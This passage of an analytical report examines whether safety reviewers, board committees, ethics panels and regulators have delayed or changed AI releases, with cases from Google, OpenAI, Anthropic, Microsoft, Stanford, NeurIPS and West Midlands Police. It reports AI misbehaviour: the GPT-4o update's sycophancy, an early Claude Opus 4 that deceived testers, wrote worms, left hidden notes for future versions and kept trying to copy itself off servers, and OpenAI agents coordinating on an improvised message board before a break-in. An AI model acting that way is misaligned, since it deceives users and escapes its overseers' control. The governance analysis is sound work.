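They may have known anyway, because in February an employee had posted a message calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed the message, and many agreed that the chatbot often got simple facts wrong. Another employee found that Bard's advice on landing a plane would regularly have led to a crash.

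Google told the Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these internal debates. That would mean the objectors helped make the approval conditional. But employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had already decided in December that the public might forgive a new product's faults if the company called it an experiment. If that is right, Google chose the label three months before the evaluation, and the reviewers were responsible only for any guardrails it added afterwards.

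The reviewers also had little support. In December Gennai had told her group it might have to compromise to speed up releases. Products still needed a perfect score for child safety, but she suggested 80% or 85% might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. Employees said management had told ethics staff not to get in the way of generative AI products, and two said ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority, and some of its staff thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

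### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

Before each launch, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the new model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that this version "felt" slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Results from its other tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version.

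OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions, and it chose to launch. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

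OpenAI has since called the launch "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the company's biggest mistake was to overrule the testers on the basis of automated tests and user trials.

It is easier to see in hindsight that the testers' unease was a warning. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers had felt the same unease about the others, and those had gone well, their unease about this one would have been very weak evidence of a problem. We know about this objection only because the launch failed. But the older version was still running and users were content with it, so OpenAI could have spent another week finding out what was bothering the testers, and the delay would have done little harm.

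The objection had more effect on later launches than on this one. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and for hallucination, in which a model makes things up, but mainly to track its progress. After the rollback it promised to:

- treat problems with a model's behavior, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch;
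- block launches on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when user trials look good;
- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's promise about testers' impressions gives testers' concerns a formal role in the launch decision. But OpenAI did not say how many testers must object or who weighs their views, so its leaders can still launch over an objection. In 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns about deception, which is at least what one would expect under the new criteria.

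### Early Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests models for deception, to test an early version. Apollo concluded, in a summary that Anthropic printed in the system card, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

Apollo had found more strategic deception in this version than in any other leading model it had studied. In some tests the model tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future versions of itself. When testers asked what it had done, it sometimes kept up the deception. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but Apollo objected because the model deceived so readily when deception was useful.

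When Anthropic released the finished model, it said that the early version had been far too willing to obey harmful instructions in its system prompt, the text that sets up a model for a particular job, and that Apollo had tested it before engineers fixed this. Most of the tests included an instruction to pursue some goal "at any cost". They also had artificial details, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", which made it hard to know how the model would behave in ordinary use. Anthropic believed that the early version's obedience to harmful instructions explained most, but not all, of Apollo's findings, and it still found the increase in deception since its previous model highly concerning.

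Anthropic never released the version that Apollo had objected to, so it did not simply overrule the advice. But it had no results from Apollo's tests on the finished model. To judge whether the problem remained, it relied on similar scenarios of its own, and concluded that the model now behaved roughly like others already on the market. Apollo did not repeat its tests, so Anthropic, which wanted to launch, decided whether the objection had been resolved. A second round would have let Apollo withdraw its objection or stand by it.

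At least one related problem remained. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4 would generally continue copying itself off the company's servers if it believed it had already begun. Anthropic had added training against this only very late, and acknowledged that the behavior was still largely present in the finished model. It did not consider this an immediate threat because models rarely start such attempts and it expected its security to stop them.

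Apollo's advice also covered use inside the company. Anthropic's reply dealt with the finished model, so it is unclear whether employees stopped using the early one.

It is hard to credit Apollo with the repairs, because Anthropic said it had already seen much the same behavior itself. A model that obeys harmful instructions is also a poor product, so engineers would probably have fixed it anyway. Apollo may have made the work more urgent. Anthropic did publish the objection in Apollo's own words on the day of the launch, when it could have embarrassed the company. The objections of Google's reviewers became public only later, when reporters described them.

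### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. Hours later, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults, which surprised his staff. The council's job, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), was to advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, but it had no power to stop a product.

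Most of what followed comes from reports in the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times, which other outlets summarized.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | OpenAI misses its original launch date |
| January 2026 | All eight council members oppose the feature; OpenAI fires Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had also opposed it |
| Early March | OpenAI postpones the launch indefinitely but says that the feature is still coming |
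| Later in March | The Wall Street Journal reports the council's opposition |
| 26 March | OpenAI confirms that it has put the project on hold, with no release date |

The council members warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find a way to access the erotic mode. One member cited users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT and said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that OpenAI had already told the council it would go ahead despite their concerns.

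Their worry about minors was well founded. OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so that error rate could have let in as many as 12 million of them.

Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president for product policy, lost her job in early January after a leave of absence. According to Landymore in Futurism, OpenAI said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI also said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised at the company.

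The timing fits both accounts. An executive who opposes a product the chief executive has announced is likely to make enemies, but her opposition does not make a misconduct complaint against her false. Knowing whether the complaint came before her objection, and how OpenAI had treated other executives accused of similar conduct, would help decide between the accounts, but neither is public.

By the end of March OpenAI had done what the council wanted, at least for the time being, though not necessarily because the council had persuaded it. In early March the company said it wanted to focus on other products first, and that internal concerns and technical problems had also played a part. Three weeks later, as Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) reports, it said it wanted long-term research on how intimate conversations with AI affect people. Employees and investors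 had worried about minors, emotional dependence and whether such a product suited OpenAI's mission. Engineers were struggling to retrain models that had long avoided sexual material and to filter illegal content out of the training data.

OpenAI was also dropping what its executives called "side quests". In the same week, it shut down its video generator, Sora, to concentrate on ChatGPT and coding tools. These cuts could have ended adult mode even if the council had approved it. But Altman had suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, which was a reason to keep adult mode, so the safety concerns may have been the deciding factor.

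The council could have influenced the outcome indirectly, through investors. OpenAI rejected its advice in January and first postponed the feature before the Journal reported the advisers' opposition, so the report cannot have caused that delay. But by the time of the final decision, investors could read that OpenAI's own experts had unanimously opposed the feature, and investors have influence over the company that an advisory council lacks. If the objection worked this way, the news leak mattered more than the January consultation.

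### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, became public on 1 October 2026. The company told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

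A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another internal council. In it, they deny acting outside their job mandates or leaking information for a September news article about AI designs that are harder to monitor.

Each of them gave a different account of OpenAI's reasons:

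- Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which was investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. He said that OpenAI told him, without details and only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR.
- Balesni had worked on the same investigation and on an agreement between companies to keep AI models monitorable. He said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations. According to the letter, he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
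- Wang said that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not done so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, the letter adds, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI said the firings of the three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that the three had violated its policies more than once and the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment on the firings.

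OpenAI has not disclosed exactly what the three did, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Employers often have legal reasons not to discuss a dismissal. But according to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation. If so, Korbak might have broken a rule that nobody had clearly explained to him. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need the rules as they stood at the time and evidence of how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke them.

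Unlike in the other cases, none of the three said that OpenAI had fired them for opposing a particular launch. But Balesni wrote that he believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak had also helped find out why Astra-class models were harder to monitor, and this difficulty was one of the main criticisms of Astra's release.

The three worried most about the effect on the people who remained. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" and left everyone unsure where the limits were. This is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, because employees react to what they believe happened. When a company won't say what conduct led to a dismissal, a cautious employee will avoid anything similar.

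The evidence that this has happened is thin, though. It comes mainly from the three who were dismissed, who have a grievance but also know the people involved. OpenAI also abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra in the week of the dismissals, so it was still listening to some objections. Any chilling effect is likely to be strongest on staff who deal with outside evaluators, since two of the three were accused of contact with outsiders. OpenAI says it is still committed to bringing in outside evaluators, but they can do much less if the employees who work with them are afraid to answer questions.

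### What recorded dissent can show

A written objection is good evidence that someone examined the product and formed an opinion, because a committee that only signs forms will not produce one. But the objection may not have affected the release. A company could file its reviewers' objections to every launch and still release each product as planned.

An outsider has to judge whether an objection made a difference by looking at what happened next. It probably did if the company then made a change that addressed the objection and that nobody had already planned. Google may have planned to label Bard an "experiment" before reviewers objected. The repairs to Opus 4 addressed Apollo's complaint, but Anthropic already knew about the problem.

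An overruled objection does not prove that a review is a sham. If every objection succeeded, a single overcautious reviewer could stop any release. Executives may overrule a reviewer because they have better information. Overruled objections tend to become public when the product fails or an unhappy employee talks to a reporter, so the known cases probably make reviewers look wiser than they are on average.

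A review with no recorded objection is harder to interpret. The reviewers may have agreed with the launch, been afraid to object, or objected in a conversation that nobody wrote down. If the Times was right about Bard, the edited evaluation left out two reviewers' recommendation against launching.

Some doubts are never raised as formal objections. After a study of heavy ChatGPT users, OpenAI's safety researchers had the idea of prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, according to a New York Times investigation republished by the MIT Media Lab. They were not sure how hard to push the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The idea lapsed for months, though nobody had refused it and the researchers had made no formal objection, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users.

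An anonymous channel can help people who are afraid to speak up. When current and former employees called for better whistleblower protection in 2024, OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). But a concern raised on a hotline may never reach the people deciding on a launch, and it isn't recorded as an objection in their minutes.

As with a run of approvals, a long run of launches without a recorded objection is more informative than a short one. If at least one reviewer had serious doubts about one launch in five, and every doubt reached the minutes, 20 launches without a recorded objection would be very unlikely (about 1%). If such doubts arose only once in 20 launches, the same record would mean very little. Its significance therefore depends on how often reviewers privately disagree, which can't be learned from the minutes.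 An auditor would have to ask reviewers in confidence, and would also want to know who speaks in the meetings, a question researchers have studied on ethics boards.

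## Have boards or governments held back a release?

The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has testified under oath that the committee has twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. This is the best public evidence that a board has held back an AI release, although outsiders don't know which models they were. Governments' effects are easier to see. Regulation, mostly data protection law, has probably delayed or prevented dozens of launches in the EU and the UK, and in 2026 US export controls led Anthropic to pull models it had already released.

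### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In 2024 OpenAI turned the committee into an independent part of its board. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and Sam Altman left the committee. One of its first jobs was to review the criteria OpenAI had used to decide whether o1, a new model, was fit to launch, along with the results of the model's safety tests.

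The committee's powers became clearer in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and the original nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics who call the restructuring "a major loss for the public", has checked them one by one. Several concern launches:

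- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and oversees the safety of the models that the corporation develops and deploys.
- It may require the corporation to reduce a risk, and may halt a release.
- Its chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, but can observe the corporation's board meetings.
- When the corporation's directors decide a safety or security question, they may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' profits.

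The power to halt a release goes well beyond the powers of the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's internal committee. Kolter described it more modestly in an interview published by Fortune (2025) that November. He said the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had, such as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not say whether the committee had ever used them, because its proceedings were confidential.

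He answered the question six months later, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI on 12 May 2026. He said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He added that the committee had asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, and that this had also delayed a model. He said the company had not pushed back.

Kolter had an obvious interest in showing that his committee does something, but he was under oath and gave a specific number, so it is reasonable to believe that the committee has delayed releases. It is harder to judge how much those delays mattered, because he did not give dates or reasons.

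The two requests can't have been about GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Astra, since OpenAI held those models back after he testified. One request could have caused the July 2025 delay of OpenAI's open-weight model, which Altman said was for more safety tests. In that case, we would learn from the testimony who asked for a delay we already knew about, and only the other request would be new.

We also don't know how many launches the committee had reviewed by then, so we can't calculate what share of its reviews the two requests represent.

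The lack of pushback could be a good sign if OpenAI's managers accepted the committee's reasons. But they may not have objected because the delays made little difference to the company, for instance if the servers weren't ready anyway. So we can't tell from the testimony what would happen if the committee opposed a launch that management badly wanted.

The requests for information are also ambiguous. They suggest that committee members read what staff sent them and noticed gaps, rather than approving releases automatically. But if staff had submitted an incomplete file, missing paperwork caused the delay, and the model may not have changed.

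### The committee since May 2026

The most important launch decisions of 2026 came after Kolter's testimony. Public accounts credit the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership, rather than the committee, with those on GPT-6 Astra, and the Associated Press credits OpenAI's researchers with those on GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee may have discussed both models, but there is no documented case of it delaying a release since May.

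OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. It is not clear whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures that led up to the attack. OpenAI's agents had begun exchanging messages on an improvised message board on 12 May, by coincidence the day Kolter testified. A team noticed this the same month but did not understand its significance. After the attack, the company took a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

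A board committee can't ask for a delay over a problem that staff have missed or not reported. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, and the committee's members are part-time directors. The agreements require the corporation to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, but the contract setting out this support is secret.

The committee's independence is also limited. In November 2025 it had four members, and all except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. Those three therefore had to ignore profits when they considered safety but could consider them in the rest of their work. OpenAI had promised that by late October 2026 it would appoint a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. It had not done so when the critics published their review in September, and the two directors it had added in July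 joined both boards.

The Preparedness Framework that governed Astra's launch doesn't mention the committee's power to stop a deployment, because it dates from April 2025, six months before the agreements. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". It is therefore unclear whether the right covers every major launch or only those that management chooses to classify that way.

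Even so, the critics rate OpenAI as compliant with the promise that the committee can halt releases, based on Kolter's testimony. That rating seems a little generous. Kolter described two requests for a delay, and the company agreed to both, so the committee has not had to show that it can stop a release over management's objection.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI used to share another review body, the Deployment Safety Board, with Microsoft, which sells products based on OpenAI's models. The companies set up the board in 2021. Microsoft told the UK government in 2023 that the board had to review any model that reached certain levels of ability, either before its first release or before one of the companies used it in a product. Staff documented the risks they had found and what they had done about them. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product.

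The board is not known to have postponed any product. The best-known story about it concerns Microsoft's quiet test of GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes an investigation by The New Yorker, which found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft had gone ahead without clearance from the board.

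Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, gave a similar account in her testimony at the Musk trial. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she thought companies should "set strong precedents" while the stakes were low, so that people would follow the process reliably once models became more powerful.

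Microsoft's 2023 document gives GPT-4 as an example of a model the board had reviewed. That can be true even if the Indian test came first, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 after the test but before its public launch in March 2023. But anyone who read only the document would assume that the board reviewed the model before any users had access to it.

Microsoft skipped the board's review, so even a strict board could not have protected the people in India who were using GPT-4 without knowing it. The episode doesn't show that the board approved everything it reviewed, because a strict board would have given Microsoft more reason to avoid review.

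### The US federal review

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary program in which developers can submit a new model for a federal security review 30 days before releasing it. *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing*, a summer 2026 article by the privacy software company Captain Compliance, adds that the government was still working on a fuller framework, expected to apply only to the most advanced models.

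In early August officials briefed some companies on the framework. Axios reported that important questions were still open, including how long a review would take, who would carry it out and what the government hoped to learn. In July, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy* (Nolan, 2026) had quoted Microsoft's president as calling that policy "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

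Very little is known about how the program has cleared models, or whether it has ever asked a company to wait. OpenAI seems to have decided on its own to delay Astra, since the White House official who confirmed the delay said that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration.

The government also appears to have had little time for a full review of Astra after its dangerous abilities became known. To give the government 30 days before the launch on 3 September, OpenAI would have had to submit Astra by 4 August. Three days after that date, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of ability in cyberattacks. Either OpenAI submitted the model before it knew how capable it was, or the government had less than 30 days to consider the most worrying finding.

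A company facing a 30-day review may still launch on schedule if it submits the model while running its own tests, but waiting until everything is finished could delay the launch by a month. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that slowing American releases by even a month could cause the country to lose its lead, though he also wants the government to see new abilities early. Officials have tried to reassure the industry. Joseph Alm of the Department of Homeland Security told a security conference in August, "We’re not trying to slow them down".

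### Export controls on Claude

The US government has had a much more visible effect through export controls. According to *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a GovAI report, the controls led Anthropic to pull Claude Fable, which was on general sale, and the version of Mythos reserved for vetted organizations. Captain Compliance describes the measures as temporary limits on foreign access, which the administration later withdrew, and writes that people in the industry found such actions unpredictable.

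The export controls are stronger evidence of government power than anything known about the voluntary review. Anthropic had already approved and launched Fable, and would almost certainly have kept selling it abroad without them. But the government acted after the launch, and its concern was which countries should have the technology. It could object to exporting a model even if the model was safe enough for American customers.

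The controls may also pressure developers to take part in the voluntary review. A developer that has seen the government cut off a competitor's foreign customers has a good reason to submit its next model and listen to any objections. If companies respond this way, the government could delay or change releases without issuing an order, and the public would see only a later launch date.

### Late releases in the EU and the UK

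The GovAI report has much better data on delays than exist for any internal review. Its researchers examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They looked for models that reached the EU or the UK later than the US, or never, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

The report found that 11% of releases (about 41) reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7% (about 26) for the UK. It gives a total of 68 cases, so a model that was late or missing in both places apparently counts twice. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% for the EU and 15% for the UK.

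The researchers tentatively name regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases (82%). In nine others, the main cause seems to have been something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. Those 56 cases are about 7.5% of the 750 possible delays (375 releases, each counted once for the EU and once for the UK).

Most of the regulatory obstacles came from data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Products that handle images, sound or live video seem to have faced more obstacles than text products. The two sets of laws are broadly similar, but the EU enforced its rules more aggressively and took longer to clarify how they applied to language models. These delays show that a regulator can keep a finished product off the market. They are weak evidence that a regulator would stop a model because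 it could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, since such risks were rarely, if ever, the issue.

Delays became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies held back a model from the EU or the UK after releasing it to the public in the US. The report suggests that the companies may have become better at compliance, or that regulators had made the rules clearer. If the first explanation is right, this is anticipatory compliance, and the law may be having more effect on products even as delays fall.

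In August 2026 the EU gained the power to inspect models due for release, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers, according to a news report that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted as *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The relevant part of the EU's AI Act had already applied for ten months of the period GovAI studied, and GovAI found no strong evidence that it had delayed anything. But the EU could not yet enforce those rules, so the finding is a poor guide to what developers will do now that it can.

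### Why internal reviews have no such dataset

GovAI could measure regulatory delays because they affect only some markets. When a model is available in the US but not in Europe, the US launch date roughly indicates when it could have launched in Europe. An internal safety review usually delays a model everywhere, leaving no other market for comparison.

In a hypothetical case, a company plans to launch in both the US and the EU on 1 April. Its review body asks for more tests, which moves the US launch to 15 April, and a data protection problem holds up the EU launch until 1 May. GovAI's method would record a 16-day delay in the EU and none in the US. A researcher would need the company's original plan to find the two weeks that the review added.

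Researchers also have to decide what counts as a release. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in the US, people in the EU had to wait 71 days for the web app, but European developers could build the model into their own software from the first day. Whether the launch was delayed in the EU therefore depends on the product. Internal reviews make this harder, since a company may let its staff use a model first, then a few partners, and finally the public.

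| What a dataset needs | Regulatory delays | Delays from internal reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All the cases, including launches that went smoothly | Companies announce their US releases | Companies rarely announce models they drop |
| A date to compare with | The US launch | The planned launch date, which is usually secret |
| A definition of release | Web app or developer access | Also use by staff and selected partners |
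| A reason for the delay | Public statements and known legal disputes | Test results, minutes and internal messages |

The last row describes a weakness even in GovAI's data. Companies often explain their own delays, and one that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it for a product that wasn't ready. The researchers could at least check such a claim against what regulators had said and done in public. When a company attributes a delay to its own internal review, it usually also holds all the evidence.

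OpenAI could fill in much of the missing information about its board committee without revealing anything sensitive about its models. For each of Kolter's two requests, it could publish the model's name, the launch date planned at the time, the reason for the request and the date the committee was satisfied. It could also publish how many launches the committee has reviewed.

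## How often do AI ethics boards with published records refuse?

Refusals are very rare in the published counts. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review refused none of the first 41 research proposals it considered, though it sent 16 back for changes. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021. Microsoft's reviews are more like launch reviews, but its 2026 figures cover submissions, not outcomes.

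### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford set up its review in 2020 to consider harms that university ethics boards usually leave out. Under US rules, those boards must protect study participants and should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's results. A team that builds a surveillance tool from public data may therefore never need a board's approval.

*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes how Stanford tied the review to funding. Researchers who want a grant from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI must explain how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. The institute chooses on merit which proposals it wants to fund, then sends only those to a panel of professors from different fields. At least two panel members read each proposal and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel discusses the most worrying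 proposals and decides which researchers must respond to its comments. The institute releases no money until the panel has finished, but it makes the final decision and can fund a project the panel opposes.

In its first year the panel sent back all six of the large proposals and 10 of the 35 smaller ones. Three of the smaller ones went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 7%. The panel treated refusal as a last resort, and its members disagreed about how readily to recommend it.

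Some of the changes were much more demanding than others. One research team planned to build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers, which students the data would represent, and whether a system designed to keep students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team agreed to design the tutors for use with a teacher in the room and to test them with diverse groups of students.

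The panel asked less of a team developing a sensor for stress at work. The team had acknowledged that employers or governments might use the sensor for surveillance, but its reply to the panel covered only data protection, not what would happen once companies sold the technology. The panel accepted a promise to explain the sensor's privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper on the project. Keeping that promise takes a few paragraphs of writing and does not stop an employer from misusing the sensor.

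Bernstein and colleagues also surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 smaller projects, and 23 replied. About 58% said Stanford University's Ethics & Society Review had influenced their project's design, with a wide margin of error (37% to 77%). If the review influenced none of the 12 who didn't reply, the figure would be about 40%. A few researchers had applied to the program because it included the review, so they were probably easier to persuade than most.

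The share of researchers who reported an influence was only slightly higher, at 67%, among those the panel had required to respond. Comments that researchers were free to ignore therefore also seem to have changed some projects.

Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million by November 2024. If a proposal's risks still outweigh its benefits after every feasible change, the panel discusses this with the researchers and informs the funder. Stanford HAI did not say how often this had happened or how many proposals, if any, were refused.

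In one of its examples, a team proposed software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. Someone could also use the software to design poisons, which is the kind of danger that AI developers test for. The team planned to publicize the proper uses and monitor users, but the panel wanted stronger protection. After consulting policymakers, companies and other scientists, the team concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate and voluntarily returned to the panel for help. The panel then developed its own framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

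### West Midlands Police

The data ethics committee in the West Midlands of England publishes far more about individual cases than Stanford does, but it cannot refuse a project. The region's Police and Crime Commissioner, an elected official who oversees the force, set it up in 2019 to advise on police data and AI projects. *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes the committee's role as purely advisory. The chief constable or the commissioner decides whether a project goes ahead, and the committee has no budget of its own.

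*A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (Oswald, 2022) counts 18 projects that the committee reviewed between April 2019 and September 2020. The force's Data Analytics Lab submitted 13, a national police analytics program four, and the Home Office one. Some were meant to predict who might commit serious crimes. Others were analyses, such as a search for signs that the force treated people differently by ethnicity or sex.

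Oswald, who chairs the committee, acknowledged that readers might think she was too close to it. She argued that it had put useful pressure on the force to improve. But the committee relied on the police to explain how they would use each tool and had not yet been able to check one in live use, so it couldn't easily tell whether officers followed its advice.

The committee, now called the Ethics Panel, does report some changes. The main example in its *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* is Andi-Esra, a chatbot that answers calls to the police's non-emergency number. After panel members raised concerns, the police told callers that they were not talking to a real person and let them bypass the chatbot to reach one.

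The panel also considered an algorithm that estimates whether people involved in a stalking case will cause or suffer serious harm. It worried about false alarms and missed cases, and asked the police to bring the project back after more development. This is the closest the annual report comes to describing a delay, and the report gives no totals.

The panel wrote that account of its own influence, and other records are less flattering. In the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Responses and Advice* (2020), a reviewer asked for outside legal advice on a modern slavery project if the existing advice came from inside the police. The written reply confirmed that the police's own lawyers had given the advice, but said it was "not clear what is to be gained" by seeking more.

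In September 2025 the panel heard a question about how the police would control use of Microsoft's Copilot and whether officers would get training. The JC, a British Jewish newspaper, reports that an assistant chief constable replied that a policy already covered this. A month later the police used AI in a report that justified banning Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a match at Aston Villa, and the report cited a match that never took place. The panel had not reviewed the report, so the police didn't override its advice, but the policy evidently failed to prevent the mistake.

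Oswald and colleagues, whose study included 26 interviews, concluded that a committee like this can help only if the chief constable and the commissioner visibly champion it. In March 2024, the committee's chair asked whether a senior police representative would attend future meetings, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024).

The number of tools in use doesn't show how many projects the committee refused. West Midlands Police said in reply to an information request that they were using four machine learning models. That is far fewer than the 18 projects from the committee's first 18 months, but many of those were analyses that the police may never have intended to turn into permanent tools.

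### NeurIPS

Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS can have a paper rejected for ethical reasons alone. They could not do this in 2020, according to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022), but the conference changed its rules in 2021. That year, the chairs of the ethics review and of the conference program decided the most serious cases. NeurIPS reported that they rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted a small number on conditions.

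For the next year, NeurIPS (2022) reported 31 submissions with confirmed ethical problems. Two had minor problems, 25 had serious ones, and for the other four the ethics chairs recommended either rejection or conditional acceptance. The reviewers often wanted better documentation, for example of how the authors had collected their data and whether people had consented.

Reviewers had flagged 474 papers for an ethics check that year, according to later figures from NeurIPS. That was 4.37% of submissions, which implies a total of about 10,800. Even if all four of the most serious cases ended in rejection, the ethics chairs would have stopped 0.04% of submissions, 0.8% of flagged papers and 13% of papers with a confirmed problem. The 13% is the most useful figure for judging how strict the chairs were, because they had no reason to object to most submissions.

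In 2023 reviewers flagged 502 papers, but the share of submissions flagged fell to 3.77%. The organizers saw the decline as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. Researchers may have adjusted their work in anticipation of ethics review, but reviewers may also have become less inclined to flag papers.

A rejection for ethical reasons may have little practical effect. NeurIPS rejects most submissions on scientific grounds, so some papers with ethical problems would have failed anyway. Researchers have also usually finished the work by the time they submit, and can publish it elsewhere.

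### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses reviews

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI reviews products that the company wants to sell. Its Sensitive Uses program examines any use of AI that could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 1,900 submissions to the program since 2019. More than 450 of them, almost a quarter, arrived between July 2025 and June 2026. Nearly 30% of those cases were systems built for particular customers, often in healthcare or finance.

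In the same 12 months, Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 broader reviews of generative AI products and features before release. In these reviews, employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and an automated process assigns its requirements. Microsoft has added quality checks, but some of the reviews may have done little more than confirm that a team had met a standard list of requirements.

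Microsoft's chapter on release decisions describes a few cases but does not give the number of products that reviewers refused, delayed or changed. One case is Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage a calendar. It must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. Microsoft offered it to early users in March 2026 and to everyone in June. In another case, Microsoft made Copilot Health available in May to selected adults in the United States only.

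These are real restrictions, but Microsoft does not say which ones the reviewers demanded and which the product teams had already planned. A company has commercial reasons to try a new product on a few customers first.

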